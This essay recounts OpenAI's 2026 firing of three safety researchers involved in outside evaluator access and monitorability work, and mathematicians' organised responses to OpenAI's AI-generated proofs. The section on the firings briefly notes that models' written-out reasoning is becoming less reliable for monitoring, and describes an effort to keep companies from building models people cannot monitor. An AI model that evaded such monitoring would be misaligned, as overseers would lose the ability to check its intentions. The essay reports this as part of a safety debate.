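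OpenAI said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations but did not describe them, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. On October 9 the company said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

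The researchers had published their own account the day before, in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committee and two other advisory bodies. Each researcher also gave the reason for their dismissal as they understood it.

| Researcher | Reason for the dismissal | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him it was how he had communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job" |
| Wang | OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked the IT staff to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive email within minutes |
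| Balesni | He believes he put safety ahead of the company's short-term interests | He had removed sensitive details from documents and kept his managers informed |

Balesni had been trying to get several companies to agree not to build models that people can't monitor. Researchers now learn much about a model's intentions by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but that reasoning is becoming less reliable. He says he discussed the project with directors and senior executives and understood that they supported it. In September, *The Information* had published a story based on leaked information about how hard OpenAI's newest model, Astra, might be to monitor. The three denied being its source and pointed out that the story had damaged Balesni's negotiations.

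Outsiders can't tell who is right. Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason only in conversation, so there is no document to compare with the company's public statements. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing the same secrets or breaking employment rules. The researchers' explanations are specific, which makes them more credible, but people who had lost their jobs would be expected to give explanations like these. Korbak and colleagues say that over the summer the company was writing its rules as the investigation went along. It is quite possible that the researchers worked as they had that summer and that managers later judged them by a stricter standard.

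In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and accused him of leaking information. He had earlier sent the directors a memo about the company's weak security and received a formal warning for it. He says managers told him the memo was part of the reason he was dismissed, which OpenAI denied.

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees, to stop making its models harder to monitor, and to write down how staff may work with outside safety groups. They did not ask for their jobs back. The last request is the easiest to grant and would help even if OpenAI was right about the three dismissed employees, because staff can't follow rules they haven't seen. Korbak and colleagues also feared that managers would use the dismissals as an excuse to end the work with METR.

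OpenAI's and the researchers' accounts still contradicted each other in the same way when EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) covered the story again on October 23. METR's access over the next year will be better evidence of OpenAI's motives than either side's statements. If evaluators get the access that Altman promised, the company was probably enforcing a rule about secrets, but if OpenAI denies METR access, the researchers' suspicions will be much more plausible.

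The dismissals show fairly clearly that OpenAI employees can state opinions about AI quite freely but risk their jobs if they hand over the details that would let someone else check those opinions. Hundreds of employees had signed a petition warning about the AI industry, and some had attacked the political donations of OpenAI's president, apparently without being punished. Korbak, Balesni and Wang lost their jobs in disputes about information, which is also what outside evaluators most need from insiders.

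Wang urged the remaining employees to "take a stand now". The three ended their letter by reminding them that "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a slogan hundreds of employees had posted when demanding Altman's return. This time, employees did not publicly threaten to resign en masse. Microsoft had been ready to hire everyone who left with Altman, but the three had no such backer, and their colleagues could not be sure what they had done.

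### Resigning or staying to object

People who resign can say what they like, when they like, unless they have signed away the right. Kokotajlo used that freedom to expose the exit agreements, and he was still testifying to the Senate more than two years after he left. But a former employee's knowledge becomes outdated. When Kokotajlo told senators how heavily OpenAI now relies on AI for its research, he quoted a recent statement by Dan Selsam, who still worked there.

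Employees who stay know what is happening now, but their employer can cut them off without notice. Korbak says that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He lost his salary and his part in the METR work, and Balesni lost his place in intercompany negotiations that depended on his speaking for people inside OpenAI. Neither would have done that work if he had resigned in August, so staying was more useful for as long as the company let them do it.

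The exchange between Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, and Hubinger, who stayed, informed the public better than either could have done alone. Without Hubinger, the public would have heard a frightening opinion only from a young researcher who had spent four months at the company. If Coxon had not resigned, few people outside the field would have noticed Hubinger's opinion, though he could express it without leaving. The exchange gave Anthropic no particular reason to change its plans, because Coxon had already left and Hubinger had not threatened to leave.

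The employees who brought back Altman stated what they wanted and jointly warned that they might leave if they did not get it, a method that safety researchers have hardly tried. None of the 700 had to leave. Leike and Coxon both explained themselves after they had decided to leave, when concessions could no longer keep them. If 100 of OpenAI's researchers had promised in July to resign if the company refused METR full access to its records, agreeing would have done OpenAI much less harm than losing them, and each researcher would have taken less of a risk than Coxon did.

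Researchers at these companies might have trouble agreeing on a demand. Some want a slower pace and others only want better monitoring, while many fear that a walkout at OpenAI would help a less careful competitor. They may also have less bargaining power once AI does more of their work. A public list of names is also risky after October, because a manager who wants to break up the group can see who is on it. A union contract like the one Google DeepMind's London staff are seeking would protect the group's members better than a petition.

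## Mathematicians against OpenAI in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI published AI-written solutions to hundreds of open mathematical problems, and thousands of mathematicians protested how AI companies were treating their field. Some agreed to advise OpenAI on how to publish such work, while about 1,000 people pledged not to work for any AI company. OpenAI took much of the advice and helped pay for people to study its proofs, but it refused the advisers' first request, which was to stop testing unreleased models on research problems. There is no public sign that the pledge harmed the company.

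### What mathematicians objected to

In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. The company published more results in August in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and began training a new model on August 28. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, by September 21 this model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) noted that Anthropic and Google were also reporting advances.

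Mathematicians expect anyone who writes a paper to understand its argument, to have checked it themselves, and to explain it to colleagues in talks. A company that posts a proof its own staff do not understand leaves this work to other people. *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Justin Solomon, an associate dean at MIT, said he gave up on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof within the opening pages.

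Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The check shows that the argument is valid, but readers still have to work out which idea made it work and whether that idea would solve other problems. Someone also has to confirm that the computer checked the right statement. *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026) reported that readers of the Navier–Stokes proof worried that Lean had verified a weaker claim than the one in OpenAI's text.

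Mathematicians also complained about credit. A doctoral student may spend years working toward a result and have nothing left to publish once a company announces it. Many mathematicians also reject the way the companies sign their papers. According to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026), OpenAI signs as a company and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

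### From Leiden to the Mathathon

Mathematicians began with general principles. *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) reported on June 2 that a group of researchers had proposed rules to stop AI from overpowering people in mathematics. Their Leiden Declaration, which has thousands of signatures, reserves credit for humans and affirms that mathematicians "have a choice about whether and how to adopt artificial intelligence" (quoted in *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*, Math Scholar, 2026). The signatories withheld nothing from the companies, and OpenAI published its ten results two months later.

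OpenAI was already courting mathematicians. In early August it hosted a summit in San Francisco on what human experts would do if AI surpassed them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted the mathematician Daniel Litt, who thought it possible that the world would have "no high-quality mathematics research" and lose human expertise.

The first protest with a specific demand was about a student competition. The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) planned to start a "Mathathon" on October 30, in which participants would have 40 hours to try to solve open research problems by prompting AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised $2 million in AI credits, enough to give about 100 people $20,000 each.

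In *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026), students and researchers called on the organizers to suspend the event. The first four signatories were doctoral students at Caltech, and they were soon joined by Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The signatories complained that the companies saw mathematics as "an advertising opportunity" and that other people would have to check the students' hurried proofs without pay in the following weeks. They also feared that taking part could damage undergraduates' reputations. Some signatories had already suggested ways to restructure the event but were not satisfied with the organizers' answers.

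OpenAI withdrew as a sponsor on September 10, while Anthropic stayed. The timing suggests that the protest influenced OpenAI, but Anthropic faced the same signatories and complaints, so the letter alone was not enough to make a sponsor withdraw. OpenAI may have felt more exposed because it had announced more of the disputed results.

OpenAI's withdrawal also fell short of the signatories' request that the organizers cancel the event. It is unclear whether the Mathathon went ahead on October 30 or whether anyone replaced OpenAI's credits. If Anthropic supplied more credits to make up the difference, the main effect on participants would have been that they all used Claude.

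On September 11, a day after the withdrawal, 25 Fields Medal winners published the statement *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI could solve major problems. But they argued that a solution is only a stand-in for the understanding mathematicians really want, and that companies were harming the field by using famous problems as benchmarks. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the statement by September 22.

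### How OpenAI got advisers it did not choose

OpenAI responded to the medalists by asking several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. The mathematicians preferred an independent group, and OpenAI agreed, according to the resulting Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members accept no payment and offer advice to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics. They include the Fields medalists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group and helps it with legal and technical matters.

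AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared on September 21 on the blog of Terence Tao, a Fields medalist. OpenAI announced the group the same day, in the post that mentioned the 100 problems it had solved. The group's first task was to advise the company on how to publish them. One member found the way the group came together confusing, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI залучила незалежну групу математиків для оцінки результатів ШІ* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Verge.

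OpenAI gave up some control by agreeing to this arrangement. With its own board, it could have chosen the members and kept their advice private, whereas the independent group publishes its recommendations. The concession was still procedural at this stage, because OpenAI could ignore the recommendations.

The members asked other mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies in about a week. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on September 29, presents recommendations that "a clear plurality of respondents" supported. A plurality can be less than half, and people with strong opinions were probably the most likely to reply.

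The document opens with a request that AI companies stop testing advanced problems on models that outside researchers cannot use. The remaining advice is for companies that continue to do so. A mathematician who fully understands a result should publish it in the usual way, with a preprint, peer review and talks. The longer list of recommendations covers results that nobody understands yet.

### What OpenAI accepted and refused

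OpenAI published its results a week later, on October 6, and its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company drew on the group's advice. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). On October 26, OpenAI announced three more results in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. One proved the local smoothing conjecture, about how waves focus, and another disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain problems. The third concerned the forces between elementary particles.

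| Recommendation | October 6 | October 26 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop testing research problems on unreleased models | Used one and defended the practice | Did so again | Refused |
| Publish the prompts | Said that most results took a single prompt | Unclear | Partly met at most |
| Summarize the model's reasoning for each result | Published 10 summaries | Unclear | Partly met |
| Give the time and estimated cost | Gave estimates in hours of ChatGPT Pro use | Unclear | Partly met |
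| Report failed attempts and how it chose the problems | Said it had tried about 4,000 problems | Unclear | Partly met |
| Cite related work and write readable papers | Promised to improve in future releases | Called the manuscripts "raw research data" | Partly met |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub page, with rules for revisions | Used GitHub again for some texts | Partly met |
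| Provide formal proofs as far as possible | Lean material for about 42% of main results | Lean checks for the mathematics | Partly met, then met |
| Pay for human understanding through existing nonprofits | Promised workshops and conferences | Had pledged $5 million on October 15 | Met |

The number of failures is one of the most useful things OpenAI disclosed. If each of the 372 groups answers one of the roughly 4,000 problems, the model succeeded about 9% of the time, and a reader who saw only the successes could easily have assumed a far higher rate. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) also reported the number of attempts, so that number reached people who wouldn't open the repository.

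OpenAI disclosed much less in its ten reasoning summaries. The advisers had asked for one with every result, but OpenAI supplied about one for every 37 groups. They had also asked for the model's name, but OpenAI called it only "an internal frontier model". The estimate in hours of ChatGPT Pro, about three for an average result, gives mathematicians a rough idea of the computing involved but is hard to convert into money.

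The advisers wanted companies to search the literature and improve the writing before publication, because AI can do much of this work. OpenAI instead promised improvements to later releases. It also had to correct some of the mathematics, and on October 7 it withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14, 凤凰网 reported. In one of them, the model had used +1 where the paper's conventions required −1. With the sign corrected, a count that had to be zero was not, so a theorem the proof relied on did not apply. Two other manuscripts used the same method, including one on a case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

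Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low error rate, but most of the main results had no Lean material at the time, so specialists had to look for mistakes in those by reading them. The advisers had asked for formal proofs to come with a separate file stating the theorem, so that a program could compare that statement with what the proof establishes. This would address worries like those about the Navier–Stokes proof without anyone having to read the whole argument.

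The only request OpenAI clearly refused was to stop testing unreleased models. It argued that testing them on mathematics and other sciences helps it build better tools for scientists, and it was working toward releasing the model that had produced the results. Stopping would have meant giving up a valuable way to measure its progress and a steady supply of impressive announcements, while the recommendations it followed required it to give up much less.

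### Money and access

On October 15, nine days after the first release, the Simons Foundation, a large private funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to pay for human understanding (Simons Foundation, 2026). OpenAI pledged $5 million, and the repository listed 719 manuscripts by then, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). Anthropic's $5 million consists of money, computing and access to Claude. The foundation manages the grants, as the advisers had recommended, so neither company decides who gets them.

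Euronews connected the pledge to the protests in its headline, *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026). This is probably right, since the advisers had asked for this kind of support two weeks earlier. But $15 million is not a large sum for the work involved. It comes to about $21,000 for each of the 719 manuscripts, roughly what the Mathathon's sponsors had planned to give each participant in AI credits. The money also has to cover results from other companies and whatever OpenAI publishes next.

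Alonso (2026) explains in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* that the advisers also wanted mathematicians to have fair access to powerful models, because otherwise the field could divide into those who have them and those who don't. Capucci (2026), a mathematician who approved of the recommendations, highlighted their point that companies would help more by giving everyone access than by solving problems themselves.

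OpenAI has given away a lot of access since then, but the protests explain little of this. The company offered 100,000 researchers free use of ChatGPT in July, before the Mathathon letter. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) reports more than 13,000 applications by August 10, covering up to 65,000 people, for a first round of 10,000 places. On November 16, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* announced an increase in the total to 200,000. The demand gave the company good reason to expand the program even without the protests. The program also covers every field of science and gives researchers models OpenAI has released, whereas the advisers' complaint was about unreleased models.

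### Experts as shepherds

OpenAI handled the October 26 results differently. Before publishing, it asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would each gather a group to study a result and make it understandable to others. Pearl reported that many of these experts were the scholars whose work the models had built on. OpenAI also said that it did not "seek academic credit" for what its internal models discovered.

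The experts had some power over the release. They advised a different approach for each of the three subjects, and the physics group decided to hold back the AI's text and write its own account of the work. A company that wanted only publicity would have had little reason to agree to that. This may be the only case in this history where a company let outside scientists decide whether to publish its results.

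However, OpenAI chose the shepherds itself, although the advisers had said that AI companies should not direct how mathematicians come to understand these results. It admitted that its choice "shapes who gets involved first" and gives some people information before others. A shepherd can start on new papers before other specialists learn what the proof contains. If the shepherds are unpaid, OpenAI has organized the unpaid labor better but has not ended it.

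The sequence of events strongly suggests that the protests changed OpenAI's conduct between August and late October. Hairer says that OpenAI approached the mathematicians in response to the medalists' statement, and OpenAI says that it followed their recommendations. Both had reasons to say so, because Hairer was defending the group and OpenAI benefits from the group's prestige. But some of OpenAI's disclosures, such as the number of problems it attempted, closely match the recommendations and did little to flatter it. OpenAI might have published more Lean proofs without any advice, since it had already used Lean for Navier–Stokes.

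### The Association for Human Mathematics

Many mathematicians did not want to help OpenAI publish better. On September 12 the Association for Human Mathematics (2026), which aims to protect mathematicians "from the jaws of AI companies", announced its formation. Anyone can join for free. Members publicly commit never to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated text. They may also commit to avoiding AI in their core mathematical work.

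The association had 1,008 members on October 21, less than six weeks after the announcement, and 654 of them had given up AI in their research, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026). About two-thirds had chosen this stricter option, which demands much more of a member than signing a statement, because members compete for jobs with colleagues who use the tools and may finish papers faster. Still, nearly eight times as many people had endorsed the medalists' statement, which did not commit them to anything.

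The pledge resembles the one against Star Wars in the 1980s, because members refuse to take part without setting conditions under which they would. Association for Human Mathematics says that members "strive not to be complicit" in the harm that the AI industry does to society and the environment. They can avoid complicity whether or not any company responds.

On October 7 the Association for Human Mathematics also urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Its *Statements* (2026) called the previous day's release "a demonstration of power" and complained that OpenAI had claimed legitimacy from the advisory group while ignoring what the group had asked for first. The association set no condition for ending the boycott and no deadline for leaving.

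There is no public evidence that the call affected OpenAI's hiring or caused it to lose a collaborator. Within three weeks, experts had agreed to serve as shepherds. On October 22 and 23, a summit of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry recommended "sustained partnerships" between their field and AI companies, as long as mathematicians guided them, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026). The association may have discouraged some people from applying to OpenAI, but they would not appear in any published figures. Some members would probably never have taken a job there.

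The association could have more influence inside mathematics. Its working groups are drafting policies on teaching, hiring and journals, areas that mathematicians run themselves. For example, a department doesn't need OpenAI's agreement to decide how much AI-assisted papers count when hiring.

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind did

The protesters directed most of their anger at OpenAI, so its competitors offer a useful comparison. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Claude found the proof with Alpöge's guidance. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the community that maintains the language certified it as correct the next day. A 76,000-line version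 followed on November 25.

Google DeepMind published two papers in number theory on December 2. An internal version of its Gemini 4 model did the work with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and a computer checked the main theorems, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026).

Anthropic had tried to solve the most famous open problem in the field, the kind of contest the medalists had objected to ten weeks earlier. DeepMind had used a model that outside mathematicians could not test, although the advisers had asked every AI company not to. The protests therefore did not persuade either company to stop. But both gave a named mathematician a leading role, and neither published hundreds of manuscripts at once.

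All three companies now provide computer-checked proofs, so it is less likely that OpenAI did so mainly because of the advisory group. A company has its own reasons to use Lean, since a checked proof is much harder for a competitor to dismiss. The protests better explain OpenAI's count of failed attempts, its shepherds and its promise not to seek academic credit. The comparison between the companies is still imperfect, because the advisers published their recommendations for everyone and Anthropic had contributed to the same $15 million effort.

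### Advising the companies or refusing

*Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026) gives the medalist's four reasons for advising. First, mathematicians who refuse to explain how a company could do better have less right to complain when it does badly. Second, ignoring the AI companies will not make the questions about credit and understanding go away. Third, a flat refusal would let OpenAI portray mathematicians as "out of touch luddites". Fourth, Hairer had signed the medalists' statement, which asked the companies to address these problems urgently, and thought it would be hypocritical to back out when one of them offered to talk.

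Hairer also warned that nine people couldn't represent a field with such varied opinions, that the companies could disregard their advice, and that public relations departments would use whatever they said. The last prediction came true within two weeks, when OpenAI cited the group near the top of its October 6 announcement. The Association for Human Mathematics was right that this gave the company an appearance of approval it had only partly earned.

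Jérôme Buzzi, replying to Hairer's essay, doubted that OpenAI needed advice. He argued that if it had been "interested in the slightest" in academic standards, it could have hired mathematicians to help it meet them. He thought mathematicians should spend their energy organizing themselves. OpenAI already employed mathematicians, so ignorance is a poor excuse for its earlier releases. But an employee can't easily publish a list of demands for outsiders to compare with the company's conduct. The independent group could, and its public list let people see what OpenAI had left out.

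The two approaches also helped each other, though neither side planned it. The medalists' protest gave OpenAI a reason to seek advice, and the advisers turned a general complaint into specific requests that the company could meet one by one. The advisers probably also seemed more reasonable to OpenAI because the other group wanted no involvement with it. The association's members would object that OpenAI can then satisfy the moderate critics and continue doing what both groups oppose.

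Other mathematicians think a boycott would fail even if everyone agreed with its aims. Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026), in *AI and Mathematical Research*, argue that AI is already part of their field and that blanket bans would push its use out of sight or into other research communities. They prefer common rules that protect unpublished research and the people most affected. A pledge is less drastic than a ban because it binds only those who take it, but people could still use AI without admitting it.

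Some mathematicians welcome the disruption from AI. Alice Barbora Tumpach, a mathematician affiliated with Lille University, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *What AI can do for math* (2026) that she has hoped for change for decades and that AI is now bringing it. She describes herself as a woman from an immigrant family and thinks the culture of mathematics needs to change. She proposes that every paper list its author's resources, and reports that she has no professional AI account. For someone in her position, the old system was less fair than its defenders remember, and well-funded colleagues had advantages long before AI.

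Tumpach, who is not a native English speaker, also used a basic language model to correct the English in her essay. The association's second commitment forbids publishing AI-generated text, and its members would have to decide whether such corrections count. A strict reading would be hardest on mathematicians who don't write easily in English.

### What mathematicians can still withhold

OpenAI needs very little from mathematicians to produce a proof. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that OpenAI said most of its October results came from one prompt to one AI agent. If every member of the Association for Human Mathematics had refused to work for the company, the 722 manuscripts would probably have appeared on the same day. In the replacement model, OpenAI can replace nearly all of mathematicians' labor for this task, so their refusal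 could hurt only its reputation.

OpenAI still wants people to understand the results. Tao has said that proofs are going from scarce to abundant, and that people may not be able to check and understand them fast enough. An unread proof is worth less to OpenAI than one that leading specialists explain and build on, especially since the company promises that AI will speed up science. That is presumably why it offered to pay for workshops and let the shepherds help decide how to publish.

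This gives a few specialists more influence than the association's membership suggests. Perhaps a few dozen people in the world could properly explain a new proof of the local smoothing conjecture. If all of them refused, OpenAI would have a correct theorem but no respected expert to explain why it mattered. A thousand refusals from mathematicians in other subjects would make less difference. But these specialists are also the people who most want to read the proof, and each knows that a colleague may accept the invitation. OpenAI can offer an early look at the proof to whoever agrees.

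Their influence may also be temporary. Lean has already taken over much of the checking, and AI models will probably get better at explaining proofs as well as finding them. The advisers suggested that companies use AI to improve the citations and the writing. If AI learns to do this well, OpenAI will need specialists less for their explanations and more for their opinion of whether the results are important.

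OpenAI has also made itself less dependent on academic recognition. Mathematicians control journals, prizes and professorships, and could refuse them to a company. By announcing that it does not want academic credit, OpenAI conceded a point that mattered to its critics, but also left them with less to withhold. It can still tell customers and investors that its model solved the problem.

The advisory group may now have the most to withhold. OpenAI refers to the group's advice when it publishes results, and no model can replace the independent approval of nine eminent mathematicians. The members could, for example, say publicly that they will stop advising the company unless it publishes the prompts or moves its results to a repository it doesn't control. OpenAI could easily do either, and the members are unpaid, so they would lose little if it refused. Threatening to quit unless OpenAI stops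 testing unreleased models would be much riskier. OpenAI has already rejected that request once, and if it did so again, the group would lose its channel to the company.
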